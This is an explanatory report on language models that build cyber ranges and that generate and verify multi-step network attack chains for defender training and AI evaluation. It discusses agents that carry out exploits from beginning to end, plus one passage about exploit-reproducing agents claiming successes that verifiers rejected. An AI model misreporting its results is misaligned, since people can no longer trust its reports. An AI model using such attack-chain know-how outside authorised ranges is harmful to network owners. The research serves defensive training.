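# Using language models to build cyber ranges and attack simulations: training value for defenders and help to attackers

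## What a cyber range is and why people want to automate it

A cyber range is an isolated copy of a computer network where people or programs can attack and defend machines without harming anyone outside it. Armed forces, police, universities and companies use ranges to train staff and test security tools. Building a good one has usually taken specialists weeks or months. Since 2024, researchers have used language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, for parts of that work. The models can write the description of a network, choose vulnerable software for it and test the routes an attacker might take. Cheaper ranges should give defenders more practice. The same work also produces tested routes into networks, and models with practice at finding them, and both are of some use to attackers.

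The usual definition comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Cyber Ranges* defines a range as an interactive model of an organisation's network, including its tools and applications, connected to a simulated internet that carries traffic and offers web pages and email. A range also has to be isolated. *CyRIS* (Pham, Tang and colleagues, 2016) requires that no traffic leak out of the range and that trainees be unable to enter one another's copies.

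### An example network

Brackwater is an invented company that makes floor tiles. It has a web server where customers browse and order, an office network of a dozen desktop computers, and a database of customer accounts. A firewall lets anyone on the internet reach the web server but nothing else. The web server can pass orders to one computer in the office, and only office computers can open the database.

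A range builder would copy this with virtual machines, which are software imitations of whole computers. One physical server can hold many of them. The attackers in the exercise are the red team and the defenders are the blue team. *Automating the Generation of Cyber Range Virtual Scenarios with VSDL* (Costa, Russo and Armando, 2020) gives an example in which the blue team has a limited time to strengthen the network, and the red team then tries to reach particular data or take over a particular machine. At Brackwater, the red team's objective might be to read one customer's record.

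For that to be possible, the copy needs vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker can abuse. An exploit is a working way to abuse one. Publicly listed flaws carry a CVE number so that everyone can refer to them by the same name. Suppose Brackwater's web server runs an old program with such a flaw. Exploiting it gives the red team a foothold, the first machine under its control. The web server has no connection to the database, but someone has left a password on the server for the office computer that receives the orders, and the red team can reach the database from that computer. An attack chain is a series of compromises like this one, in which each makes the next possible.

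A scenario is the full description of an exercise. It covers the network, its software and weaknesses, the objectives and the conditions for success. The definition in *Automated Generation of Cybersecurity Exercise Scenarios* (Skandylas and Asplund, 2026) also includes the roles that people or programs play, and a storyline that determines which actions and goals are open to each role.

Brackwater is similar to exercises that students already do. *Security Scenario Generator (SecGen)* (Schreuders, Shaw and colleagues, 2017) describes a university exercise with a web server, an intranet server and a desktop computer. The students' attacking machine shared a network only with the web server, so they had to break into that server before they could reach the other two machines.

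### How a range differs from other exercises

Brackwater could also rehearse an attack through a tabletop exercise. Someone tells its managers that the order system has stopped working, and they talk through whom to call and what to shut down. The exercise may expose confusion over who is in charge, but it can't test whether the backups restore because it doesn't run any systems.

A capture-the-flag contest does involve software. Its most common form, according to Schreuders and colleagues, is a set of independent puzzles. Solving one reveals a short string of text, the flag, which the player submits for points. One puzzle might contain Brackwater's web server flaw and another its forgotten password, with no path from the first to the second. The boundary between contests and ranges is loose, though. In "attack-defence" contests, each team attacks the others' systems while keeping its own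 services running, so the contest is effectively a small range.

An abstract simulator models the layout of a network without running its machines. Brackwater becomes a diagram with a handful of points, and "exploit the web server" becomes a move that changes one point from safe to compromised. The main advantage is speed. *AEGIS* (Tung, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a study from a Singapore Armed Forces test centre, reports that a simulated action takes milliseconds and a real exploit takes minutes. It also notes that attack strategies a program learns in a simulator transfer poorly to real environments, which is unsurprising because a simulator includes only the difficulties its programmer thought of.

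Brackwater could also test its live network by hiring people to attack the machines its customers are using that day. No test is more realistic, but a mistake could take the shop offline. The test also needs the owner's permission, because the same attack without permission is a crime. This is why NIST stresses that a range is both safe and legal.

Researchers use the terms for types of cyber range inconsistently. *ARCER* (Lupinacci, Blefari and colleagues, 2025) lists four types that NIST recognises. Simulation ranges consist of virtual machines. Overlay ranges run on the organisation's actual network equipment, which costs more and puts that equipment at some risk. Emulation ranges use a closed physical network as the range, and hybrid ranges combine these approaches. Skandylas and Asplund instead use "simulation" for an abstract model with no machines and "emulation" for a network of virtual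 machines. In this report, a range always means one with running software. In practice, that mostly means virtual machines or containers (lighter packages that hold a program and whatever it needs to run), since physical equipment is more expensive and less flexible, as Costa and colleagues observe.

### Three uses

Training people is the most familiar use of a cyber range, and some organisations spend heavily on it. Constantin (2026), in *The FBI built a fake town to train agents for cyberattacks*, reported that the FBI's mock town in Huntsville, Alabama, covers 22,000 square feet and includes houses, a hospital, a power company and 200 servers. Instructors there simulate ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock up a victim's files and demand payment. About 1,400 students trained there between February 2025 and June 2026.

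Ranges are also used to test how far an AI model could get in a real attack. One example is *CyScenarioBench*, from Irregular, a company that evaluates the cyber abilities of AI models. *CyScenarioBench* argues that the older tests are becoming too easy for the leading models, and that isolated tasks miss the way each step of a real campaign depends on the ones before it. A model might exploit Brackwater's web server when a tester points it at the flaw, but then fail to look for a password. The tester would see that failure only if the network had other systems behind the web server.

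The remaining use is to train software agents, programs that act over many steps towards a goal. Some agents are language models that run tools. Others are smaller systems that learn by trial and error, which takes an enormous number of attempts. Skandylas and Asplund describe the common compromise of training the agent in a simulator that needs little computing power, then evaluating it on virtual machines. Their generator can therefore turn one scenario into either a simulation or a network of virtual machines, and they released 100,000 sample networks with it.

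A shortage of scenarios is a problem for all these users, but their needs differ. A class of students may need one believable scenario a term, and an evaluator needs one that behaves the same way each time. The shortage is worst for an agent in training, which needs more variety than any team of human authors could supply.

### Why ranges are expensive

Tung and colleagues report that experts needed up to 30 person-months to prepare two attack paths for a three-day scenario in CIDeX 2025, a Singaporean defence exercise. The office part of the network alone had 46 machines.

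Copying virtual machines is cheap, so the money must be going elsewhere. Acosta, Kotal and Piplai (2026), in *ScenarioForge*, locate the difficulty in coordination. The author of a scenario has to make the infrastructure, the vulnerable components, the dependencies between steps, the participants' actions and the conditions for success all agree with one another. Brackwater shows how easily they come apart:

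- An installer fetches a slightly newer version of the web program, in which the developers have fixed the flaw. The red team never gets its foothold.
- A firewall rule lets the web server talk to the database after all. The red team skips the office, and the blue team loses the part of the attack it had come to practise on.
- The password on the web server belongs to an account that nobody created on the office computer, so the chain stops halfway.
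- The exercise counts as won when someone reads a certain customer record, and the record is not in the database.

Each fault takes minutes to repair but is hard to find, because the machines all start, the web page loads, and nothing looks wrong until somebody attempts the whole attack. Every added machine or step also means more to check. Russo, Costa and Armando (2020), in *Building next generation Cyber Ranges with CRACK*, warn that a single misconfiguration can compromise an exercise and its training goals, and they conclude that only a limited number of organisations can afford live exercises of realistic complexity.

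Scenarios also lose value with reuse, which is arguably the stronger reason to automate. Schreuders and colleagues point out that once one student has solved a fixed challenge and published the answer, the challenge is of little use for teaching and no use for an exam. They cite a 2014 school competition whose organisers gave each team different flags and so detected 1,081 attempts to submit another team's. Professional exercises have the same problem. Costa and colleagues mention a range in Michigan whose only virtual setting was four buildings of a fictional town. They contrast it with NATO's Locked Shields exercise, whose organisers renew the scenario every year and use it for two days. A range owner without NATO's resources has to either reuse old scenarios or run few exercises.

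### Automation before language models

Efforts to automate cyber ranges predate the current interest in AI. In *A Survey of Cyber Range Training Exercise Scenario Description, Generation, and Execution*, Garg, Boualouache and colleagues examined 107 publications from 2010 to 2025. They cite a 2013 review of about thirty ranges, only a few of which had notable automation, and conclude that many exercises are still static and labour-intensive.

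CyRIS, which Pham and colleagues built at the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, automated the construction work. The instructor writes a three-part text file that lists the physical computers available, the machines the exercise needs with the content to install on them, and the copies to make for the class. The program starts the base machines, installs the content, then clones the machines and sets up the network. It can also plant evidence for trainees to find by running a password-guessing attack against a machine or starting a harmless program that imitates malware. It builds only what the file describes, so the instructor still has to design the exercise.

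SecGen automated some of the choosing. Its user can ask for a machine with one flaw that gives a remote attacker an ordinary account and another that raises the account to full control, without naming either flaw. The program picks matching flaws at random from its library and builds the machines, so each student can have a different target of the same general kind. Schreuders and colleagues used it for a one-day contest with 59 students from ten British universities, and no team found all 21 flags. SecGen's weakness is its library, which held more than 100 modules, but only 24 of them were vulnerabilities, and people had written every one by hand.

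In *CyExec*, Nakata and Otsuka later combined random components with containers, which need less powerful hardware than virtual machines. Skandylas and Asplund object that this system rearranges prewritten scenario fragments, which limits how much a trainee can learn from the next variant. The same must be true, to some degree, of any generator that draws on a finite set of parts.

Other researchers worked on the agreement problem directly with scenario description languages, formal notations in which an author states what must be true of the range. In VSDL, by Costa and colleagues, an author might require that Brackwater's database server run a certain operating system, have a disk above a certain size and contain a particular file, and leave everything else open. Requirements can also change over time, so that a phone moves from one network to another during the exercise. The software translates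 the requirements into logical and arithmetical constraints and passes them to a solver, a program that determines whether any arrangement satisfies them all. If none does, the requirements contradict each other or exceed the available computing power, and the author finds out before anyone has built anything. If one does, the system converts it into scripts that create the machines.

A plan can be consistent and still fail once the machines are running. Russo, Costa and Armando (2018), in *Scenario design and validation for next generation cyber ranges*, describe a system that checks the written scenario against its goals, deploys it, and then converts the proof from the first check into tests of the deployed range. Two years later, CRACK extended this approach into a full framework for design, verification, deployment and testing. Checking a deployed range by observation is called validation,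 and it matters more when a language model wrote the scenario.

These languages could not generate a scenario. Brackwater's designer can use a solver to find out that the plan is impossible, but not to decide which flaw would make a good lesson or what an attacker would plausibly want from a tile company. Skandylas and Asplund complain that the designer has to define and select every element, which is tedious and error-prone.

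### The first scenarios from language models

Language models readily invent plausible detail. In *Applications of LLMs for Generating Cyber Security Exercise Scenarios*, Mudassar Yamin, Hashmi and colleagues (2024) used OpenAI's GPT models to write exercises. Lupinacci and colleagues credit this as the first proposal to apply language models to cyber ranges. The system, CyExec (different from Nakata and Otsuka's), used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant documents and gives them to the model with the request.

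Mudassar Yamin and colleagues saw a potential advantage in hallucination, the tendency of language models to present invented things as fact, which most users regard as a defect. They reasoned that a model that invents can produce complex scenarios, including novel threats, that go beyond conventional training. The idea has some merit, because exercises are fictional anyway and a team that only replays documented incidents will be poorly prepared for a new kind of attack.

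The idea works much better for tabletop exercises than for ranges. Suppose the model gives Brackwater's web server a flaw in a version of a program that no one ever released. Managers at a tabletop exercise can still discuss their response, but a range builder has nothing to install. Mudassar Yamin and colleagues had GPT models and human experts assess the scenarios for realism and applicability. The experts' review is the better evidence, because GPT models are not very independent judges of GPT's writing. But even an expert cannot tell from reading a scenario whether its parts will run together.

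Later researchers made much the same criticism of early work in this line. Skandylas and Asplund wrote that previous scenarios from language models and other machine learning were rather like tabletop exercises, and needed further work to specify precisely and then more to deploy. Acosta and colleagues note that a model may propose unavailable software, incompatible versions, invalid settings, or objectives that the range cannot support. Their remedy is grounding, which means tying each element the model proposes to software or settings that the range can deploy. The model can still invent a story about Brackwater, but it has to pick the web server's flaw from a catalogue.

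## How a written request becomes a working network

Picking the web server's flaw from a catalogue guarantees that Brackwater's range builder has something to install, but the program may still fail to start, or the red team may be unable to reach it. Either problem can break a scenario that is realistic, detailed and made entirely of real software.

Some evaluations of AI-written scenarios assess only the written description. *Evaluating ASCERT* examined how well a prototype that generates interactive exercises reproduced documented attacks, and how consistent its scenarios were when the inputs stayed the same. Both criteria are reasonable, but a scenario could meet them without anyone having started a machine.

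A generated network may run but not match the request. *IaC Generation with LLMs* (2025) tested models on infrastructure code, the scripts that software uses to create servers and networks. Without help, the models succeeded 27.1% of the time. Structured reference material on the possible configurations raised the share of technically valid code to 75.3%, but overall success reached only 62.6% because some of the valid code did not do what the user asked for.

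Grynets, Fursov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Driven DevOps for Multi-Service Environments*, had a model write the deployment files for three applications from the applications' own code. All three ran, one of them after a version update, but the model consistently left out network segmentation, the rules that divide a network into parts and restrict traffic between them. An ordinary developer can add these rules later, but at Brackwater their absence ruins the exercise because the red team can skip the office. The model had no explicit instruction to segment anything, and an instructor who asks for a small company network may not think to give one either.

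### How ScenarioForge builds a range

ScenarioForge, by Acosta and colleagues, treats the model's output as a proposal that must pass a series of checks before the range is finished. Suppose an instructor asks it for Brackwater: a public web server, twelve office computers, a customer database that only the office computers can open, and a route the red team can take to one customer's record.

A language model first turns the request into a structured file. Conventional software picks out the explicit requirements, such as the twelve computers, and keeps them fixed while the model fills in what the instructor left open. The model can edit only this file and has no access to the network emulator or a command line, so a mistake at this point affects only the file.

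In the next step, grounding, the software looks for an installed part that could serve as each component in the file. The catalogue in the published tests held 294 ready-made vulnerable programs from Vulhub, a public collection, and 85 generators, which are small programs that produce material for the exercise, such as captured network traffic, login details, chat logs or backups. Language models helped to write the generators, but each generator had to pass tests before installation and now runs without a model. A part needs more than a matching name to be used. A service needs a compatible version and a procedure for starting it, and an objective needs both its material and a way to check the answer. If the model has invented the program on Brackwater's web server, the process stops with an error that identifies the web server.

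The software then checks whether the objectives fit together. Suppose the model has put the office computer's password in the customer database, but the red team needs that computer to open the database. A reader could easily miss this circular dependency in a written description because each requirement sounds reasonable on its own. ScenarioForge builds a graph of what each step requires and produces, and rejects the plan if the graph contains a loop or a requirement that no step supplies.

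Next, the software compiles the plan into operations for the Common Open Research Emulator (CORE), which runs the routers, machines and containers of an emulated network. Before any machine starts, the software runs one more check, called preflight, on how the parts of the plan connect. For example, it checks whether the customer record is assigned to a machine that the plan no longer contains. The instructor then sees a preview of the exact network, and any change sends the file back through grounding. The software deploys the network in CORE only after these steps.

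The remaining checks use the running network. The software confirms that the expected machines exist, that their containers are running with the right ports open, and that every file is in place. These checks show the instructor if the customer record never reached the database. To test segmentation, the software checks that Brackwater's office can connect to the database and that the web server cannot. The test of the web server is probably more valuable, because a missing firewall rule causes no visible fault.

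*FDE-Bench* (Ding, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how often things go wrong at this stage. It set agents 136 tasks in deploying ordinary software and checked in order whether each system built, became ready, behaved correctly and matched its specification. Of the 313 unsuccessful attempts, 110 failed at readiness, more than at any other step. A system can pass the readiness step with a health check that tests nothing, which is a good reason to run the later checks too.

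Finally, a script goes through ScenarioForge's objectives in order and records each as passed, failed, inconclusive or skipped. The script can complete some steps itself, such as retrieving a file over an ordinary web connection. For vulnerable programs, ScenarioForge checks only that the program is running and that the conditions for an exploit are present, and leaves the exploit to a participant or a separate tool. Brackwater could therefore pass every automatic check even if the intended attack on its web server would fail. *RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) closes this gap by having an agent carry out the whole attack before a range is accepted.

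### The comparison on 50 requests

Acosta and colleagues tested the first half of this process by running ScenarioForge on 50 written requests with two models. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI introduced in June as its flagship (*Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, 2026). The other was Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba released it in August. The researchers also gave Sol the same requests without ScenarioForge and had it write CORE's file format directly. They did this five times, with more guidance each time.

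The requests ranged from plain networks of routers and hosts to combinations of services, firewalls, vulnerable programs and background traffic. The largest network had 15 hosts. Together, the requests contained 160 requirements that could be scored, such as a certain number of routers or a named service.

| Condition | Networks built (of 50) | Demands met (of 160) |
|---|---|---|
| ScenarioForge with Qwen3.8 | 50 | 160 |
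| ScenarioForge with GPT-5.6 Sol | 50 | 160 |
| Sol alone, asked for a CORE file | 4 | 88 |
| Sol alone, plus an example of the file's structure | 28 | 136 |
| Sol alone, plus the permitted names for machines and services | 38 | 139 |
| Sol alone, plus the terms for firewalls and address translation | 38 | 146 |
| Sol alone, plus guidance on container images | 41 | 147 |

Sol scored 4 out of 50 mostly because it failed to write CORE's format correctly, not because it misunderstood networks. CORE loaded 35 of the other files without reporting an error but found no machines in them. It rejected ten more, and one request produced nothing to score. A test that checked only whether the file loaded would have given Sol 39 out of 50. Showing Sol one example of the structure produced the largest single improvement. With all the guidance, Sol met every demand in 38 of the 50 requests. It failed to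 build a network in nine, each time because CORE rejected the file.

The comparison is lopsided, though, because a model inside ScenarioForge had a catalogue, a compiler, a validator and a chance to repair its work, while Sol working alone had none of these. The result shows that the whole package beats a single unaided answer, which few people would doubt. It does not show how well Sol would do as an agent that had CORE's documentation and could load its own file, read the error and try again. That seems the more natural way to use such a model now, and I expect the gap would be much smaller.

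ScenarioForge also uses many more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Sol used about 41,000 per request with ScenarioForge, compared with roughly 3,000 alone with full guidance. With ScenarioForge, Qwen used about 90,000 tokens per request and took a median of 94 seconds, compared with 37 seconds for Sol.

Acosta and colleagues conclude from the tie between Qwen and Sol that model size was not decisive. That is fair for these requests, but both models got full marks, so the test could not show whether one was more capable. If the result holds for harder requests, a university or an army could generate ranges on its own computers without sending a description of its network to an AI company.

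The researchers had Sol write all 50 requests and their expected answers, and finalised both before running the test. This might have favoured Sol, but Sol did badly alone and only tied with Qwen inside ScenarioForge, so any advantage was small. A bigger concern is that every request specifies the number of routers and hosts, and ScenarioForge has software specifically for turning explicit numbers into fixed requirements. Real instructors are vaguer. A request for "a company like Brackwater, suitable for second-year students" leaves much more open, and counting routers won't show whether the resulting network suits it.

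### Built, started and ready to attack

In this comparison, "built" means only that CORE read the file and laid out the network, without starting the machines. In a separate run, Acosta and colleagues started all 100 ScenarioForge networks, waited 60 seconds and checked them. On the first attempt, 46 of Qwen's 50 networks and 47 of Sol's 50 passed.

One of the seven failures passed on a second try with no changes. The other six passed after the researchers swapped in containers that had already run on the test machine. That machine had an ARM processor, and programs compiled for one type of processor often won't run on another. Brackwater's web server could be a real program with a real flaw and a catalogue entry, and still fail at startup for this reason. Grounding should reject such a mismatch, so the catalogue's information about those containers was presumably incomplete. The run covered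 only ScenarioForge's networks, so it is unclear how many of the 41 that Sol built alone would have started.

Both tests also left out the attack chain, because the researchers switched off the later stage in which ScenarioForge arranges the objectives. They tested that stage separately on 226 fixed scenarios, which they have since released. Software expanded 30 templates into these scenarios by varying the layout and parts. The scenarios contain 867 objectives in total, most often four each and at most ten. All 226 passed construction, deployment and the checks on the running network. Each took between 74 seconds and 12 minutes when the containers were already on the disk.

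The 226 scenarios show that ScenarioForge can reliably turn a finished plan into a running exercise. They are weak evidence of how it would handle a new request, because every plan was already complete and used parts from a catalogue that the team had validated. The team had also left out ten entries that depended on outside online services, and had repaired several faults in CORE itself. Slightly more than half the objectives involve a vulnerable program, which the automatic checks don't exploit. Even combined with the 50 out of 50, this result doesn't show that ScenarioForge can turn any written request into a working attack exercise. Acosta and colleagues say that neither test can substitute for the other.

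### Getting the file right

Giving a model the manual can help if much of its difficulty lies in the file format. ARCER, by Lupinacci and colleagues, does this for CyRIS, the older program that builds ranges from description files. The researchers supplied the CyRIS paper, the user guide and six sample files, which came to 28 pages after they removed irrelevant material. For each request, ARCER retrieves the eight most useful passages and the model uses them to write a file. A checker then tests the syntax and returns any errors for correction. If the user agrees, ARCER also starts the range.

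In a first test with ten simple requests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone produced no correct files, even with details of the syntax in its instructions. With access to the manual, it produced six. Three of the other four files had errors such as wrong indentation, which the checker caught. The fourth failed because the user had left out information CyRIS needs, which the full system could ask for. The full system produced correct files for all ten requests.

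Experts then wrote 20 harder requests, and ARCER had three attempts at each. It completed 18, only four of them on the first attempt. One scenario that used every feature of CyRIS failed because the file exceeded the model's token limit. The checker covers only syntax, so the experts also inspected the files and ranges by hand. They found semantic errors in five of the 18. Three were minor, such as a changed username, but two affected important elements, such as a simulated attack. The reported success rate is 90%, but only 13 of the 20 requests produced a range with no errors.

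ARCER also has no equivalent of ScenarioForge's grounding. The manual shows the model how to write a request for a machine, but ARCER cannot check in advance whether CyRIS supports everything in the request. For example, CyRIS offers only one network layout. If Brackwater's instructor asks for another, ARCER may write the file anyway, and the problem appears only when CyRIS tries to build the network. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) adds that ARCER does not assess whether a scenario is realistic, covers the relevant threats or teaches anything. The ScenarioForge tests did not assess these things either.

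Error messages can give a model much of the information it would otherwise need from the manual. In *AgentCyTE*, Rodriguez, Acosta and colleagues (2025) had models write CORE files and correct them from the errors. Simply repeating this didn't work well, because the models kept making the same edit whether or not it had helped. The researchers therefore required the model to propose several explanations for the error before changing anything, and then write a separate fix for each. The system tests all the fixes and continues with the best one.

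Between 17% and 28% of files passed on a single attempt, depending on the model. With up to six rounds of correction and five fixes per round, pass rates for files written from scratch rose to 84% for Claude, 92% for GPT-4 and 94% for GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Pass rates for small edits to an existing network were between 95% and 99%. Part of the gain must come simply from having up to 30 more tries.

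These percentages show only how often the files matched a schema, a formal description of the format. The researchers left live checks in CORE for future work. The lessons the system accumulated were also about the format, such as a list of the five permitted patterns for network traffic. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the models learned the format's rules without understanding what the rules were for. For example, a Brackwater file that mistakenly connects the web server straight to the database would still satisfy the schema. AgentCyTE includes a tool that would expose the mistake by having every machine try to contact every other, but the success rates don't depend on it.

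### Second opinions and rejected drafts

A second language model may be able to catch configurations that fit a schema but don't make sense. In *Generation and Validation of Configuration Management Code for Cyber Range Environments*, Lee, Ismail and Roberts (2026) use one model to write instructions for SaltStack, a tool that installs and configures software across many machines, and another to validate them. They present the system as a demonstration of the approach's potential.

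The second model might well notice that Brackwater's web server shouldn't hold a database administrator's login, even though the code that puts it there is syntactically valid. But the model reads only the code and does not observe the machines. If both models treat the same nonexistent version of a program as real, the review will miss the error, which a simple catalogue search would catch. A second model is therefore useful alongside grounding and runtime checks, but it is a poor substitute for them.

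Kampakis, Rovai and colleagues (2026), in *Proving the Utility of Large Language Models in Cybersecurity Simulations*, took a simpler approach and discarded drafts that failed. Their configurations were for NASim, an abstract simulator that needs no software installed on the simulated machines, but the parts of each file still have to agree. For Brackwater, one table would show which parts of the network connect, and a separate list would give the firewall rules for each connection in each direction. If the model writes a rule for traffic from the web server to the office but omits the entry for the return direction, NASim will not start.

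The researchers compared three ways of asking, with 25 attempts each. Filling in a template gave valid configurations 40% of the time, written instructions 55%, and adapting a known working example 70%. The last two figures can't be exact, since neither 55% nor 70% of 25 is a whole number. The advantage of adapting an example fits the result for Sol, which improved most when it was given one.

Kampakis and colleagues also found that when they had the model fix an error and memorise the corrected file as a good example, its later files contained more subtle bugs. They got better results by keeping one fixed example and discarding every draft that failed. They observed this while writing prompts and did not measure it. The finding is compatible with AgentCyTE's success, because AgentCyTE's loop repairs the file at hand, whereas the trouble here came from carrying a long, messy conversation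 into the next file. ScenarioForge also avoids this problem, by checking each repaired draft against the original requirements. Discarding drafts suits a simulator better than a range, where a failed deployment can waste several minutes.

A valid configuration may still describe a network that no one can break into. Kampakis and colleagues ran a conventional learning program against five of the generated networks, and it failed to find a way through four of them. They attribute this to the program rarely receiving a reward to learn from. Attack scripts written by a language model did far better, and the best succeeded in 94.5% of 6,000 runs across those five networks and a standard one. But the researchers prompted the model for code that would emulate the network from its configuration file, so the scripts appear to have attacked their own copies of it. Their success is weak evidence that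 the four networks can be broken into in NASim itself.

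## How attack paths are assembled and checked

Suppose Brackwater's range builder picks vulnerable programs for the web server, the office computer and the database, and confirms that an attacker can exploit each one. These three flaws may still not form an attack chain. The flaw in the web server might only let the red team read files, while the attack on the office computer requires running a program on the web server. In that case the red team can't get past the web server, even though all three exploits work.

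Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel argued in *MulVAL* (2005) that judging a flaw's effect on a network requires considering how several parts of the network interact. Their software used logic to derive multi-step attacks from formal descriptions of flaws, but Tung and colleagues point out that it did not test whether the exploits worked. Jiang and colleagues built RangeFactory to run such tests automatically on a large number of networks.

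### Two conditions for a chain

Jiang and colleagues say that a chain must satisfy two kinds of dependency. A capability dependency means that each compromise must give the attacker what the next one requires. The Brackwater example fails here. A runtime dependency means that each attack must still work from the attacker's new position. Even if the web server's flaw did let the red team run programs, the exploit for the office computer might still fail from there. It worked in a laboratory, where the attacking machine had every tool installed and no firewall blocked its connections. Brackwater's web server may lack a tool, or the firewall may block a connection that the exploit needs.

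A range builder can check capabilities without starting any machines if someone has accurately recorded what each exploit requires and what it gives the attacker. The builder can also check some runtime dependencies this way, such as whether the firewall allows a connection, because the builder wrote the firewall rules. Other runtime dependencies appear only when the machines run together.

Testing every combination would expose most of these problems but take far too long. RangeFactory had 239 vulnerable programs, which gives about 13.5 million ways to fill three positions in order. At its average of 16.2 minutes per test, trying them one at a time would take about 415 years. RangeFactory therefore uses its records to rule out as many combinations as it can, and runs the attack only on those that remain.

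### From 257 environments to 1,148 ranges

RangeFactory starts with existing environments, each containing one vulnerable program. Some come from Vulhub, the collection that ScenarioForge also uses. Others come from *CVE-Factory* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), whose agents turn the short public entry for a flaw into a working environment with tests. After removing duplicates and programs that an attacker can't reach over a network, Jiang and colleagues had 257 candidates.

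An agent attacks each environment on its own, using public material about the flaw. Another agent then uses the resulting access to find out what it allows, such as whether the compromised machine can contact others. The results go into a record of what the attack needs, what it grants and how the agent carried it out. This worked for 239 of the 257 environments. The other 18 had missing files or did not behave the same way each time.

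RangeFactory builds only on capabilities that a probe has confirmed. It keeps a note of those that the agent merely inferred or that the documentation mentions, but doesn't use them. This caution seems justified. *One Pipeline Does Not Fit All* (2026) describes another system in which agents reproduce listed flaws. In the 85 cases with both an agent's report and a separate verifier's verdict, the verifier rejected five successes that agents had claimed. An independent replay reproduced only 36 of 51 claimed effects. A false record would do more damage in RangeFactory, because many ranges can reuse it.

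The software also generates five network templates to hold the programs, based on public reference designs. Each template has three layers, with one open position per layer. Brackwater would fit, with the web server at the front, the office behind it and the database at the back. Each template comes in four sizes, from about 7 visible machines to about 50. The additional machines play no part in the chain, but an attacker has to sort through them.

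RangeFactory then fills the positions from front to back. It drops a combination as soon as a program needs something that the earlier compromises don't provide, or has a recorded runtime requirement that the network can't meet. It examined 23,789 proposed combinations and kept 1,840 (460 chains in four sizes each). It deployed all 1,840, and an agent with the recorded procedures tried to carry out each attack from beginning to end. A verifier checked whether the agent had reached a hidden objective on each machine in the right order. The agent succeeded in 1,148 ranges, or 62.4%.

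Those 1,148 ranges contain 287 distinct chains, each in four sizes. The number of chains is the better measure of variety, and Jiang and colleagues use it as their sample size when they calculate uncertainty. The chains use 213 of the library's 239 programs.

The totals also imply that every chain either passed at all four sizes or failed at all four. This is surprising, because agents often fail an attack once and complete it on another try. Perhaps a success at one size helped the agent at the others, in which case the four results are not independent.

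### What a range costs

Testing 1,840 candidates at 16.2 minutes each takes 496.8 worker-hours, where a worker is one computing process. That is 26 minutes for each of the 1,148 accepted ranges, including the time spent on candidates that failed, or about an hour and 44 minutes per distinct chain. Many workers can run at once, so the job could finish in a few days or less.

The 26 minutes covers only the first attempt at each candidate, not retries, attacks on the original 257 environments, or building those environments. Luo and colleagues report that their system takes 48 minutes on average to reproduce a flaw, compared with the 5 to 24 hours that experts report. At 48 minutes each, the 257 environments would have added about 11 minutes per accepted range. Fees are also modest. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025) reports an average cost of $2.77 per flaw, and *One Pipeline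 Does Not Fit All* reports $2.79.

But these systems fail often. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* reproduced 428 of 841 listed flaws, and 66.2% of the 454 recent ones that Luo and colleagues tried passed a manual check. RangeFactory's success rate at this stage was higher, at 93%, because it started with environments that were already expected to work. The rate would likely be lower for flaws taken straight from the public list.

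The larger omission is that Jiang and colleagues did not record how long people spent defining the categories of capability, writing the software that recognises different kinds of successful attack, and choosing the reference designs. They claim only that no one has to choose the programs, deploy the network or judge success for each new range. That saves substantial time for someone who wants a thousand ranges, but for someone who wants two, the preparation could easily take longer than the work it replaces. The 26 minutes therefore can't be compared with the 30 person-months that two attack paths took at CIDeX.

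Some ranges built by hand include obstacles that RangeFactory's lack. For *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), six security experts, each with more than five years' experience, built a set of tests that includes eight ranges with 156 internal machines, only 43 of which belong to an attack chain. Some of these ranges restart machines during the attack, run antivirus software, or include a simulated defender who reacts to suspicious activity. RangeFactory's background machines make the attacker search longer but don't respond to the attack. However, *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a survey of automated attack testing, observes that existing multi-machine test networks are still limited in scale and complexity.

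### Why the whole attack has to run

Jiang and colleagues tested how much the matching helps by choosing programs in four ways, with 200 combinations for each. They then deployed the networks and had the agent attempt the attacks as usual.

| How the programs were chosen | Network passed its checks | Whole attack completed |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 88.5% | 4% |
| From descriptions of the flaws and services | 91% | 13.5% |
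| From confirmed capabilities | 94% | 43.5% |
| From confirmed capabilities and recorded runtime requirements | 95% | 60% |

Confirmed capabilities made the largest difference, while the published descriptions helped only a little. A language model that reads a catalogue and picks flaws that seem to go together may therefore choose badly, because a description may explain what is wrong with a program without making clear what an attacker could do next.

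The checks on the network itself barely distinguish good combinations from bad ones. Of the 200 random combinations, 177 produced a network that ran properly, but only eight of the 200 had an attack the agent could complete.

Even with full matching, the network checks passed far too many networks, 190 of the 200. The agent completed the attack in 120 of those, 89 on its first attempt and 31 after retries. The other 70 ran correctly, but no one had shown that the attack was possible in them.

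Of the 101 first attempts that failed, the researchers' software attributed 77 to the agent's execution of the attack and 24 to a conflict between the chosen programs and their new surroundings. All 31 successful retries came from the group of 77. The remaining 70 therefore seem to consist of 24 networks with an identified conflict and 46 in which the agent never succeeded. Some of those 46 may be good ranges that needed a better attacker, so it would be wrong to call all 70 broken.

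Diagnosis helped the retries succeed. Before each one, a diagnosing agent read the record of the failure and located the step that had gone wrong. When the researchers instead gave the attacking agent 100 more turns with no diagnosis, it recovered only 14 of the 77. The diagnoses also improved later combinations. Keeping a record of the 24 known conflicts reduced the number that recurred in the next batch from 21 to eight.

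These results matter for ScenarioForge because its automatic checks don't try the exploits. In the example Acosta and colleagues describe most fully, the software tests each connection between machines separately rather than following one attacker along the whole route. RangeFactory's figures don't apply directly, because many of ScenarioForge's objectives need no exploit. Still, 70 of RangeFactory's 190 networks were unproven, which is a good reason to run the steps that do need an exploit before a class arrives.

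### What acceptance guarantees

Each range that RangeFactory accepts comes with a record of one complete, successful attack. This is strong evidence that the exercise can be won, much stronger than a model's opinion that the plan looks sound. But it does not show that the rest of the range matches its description. A flaw might behave differently after it is moved to a new network, or the record might misstate what access the flaw gives.

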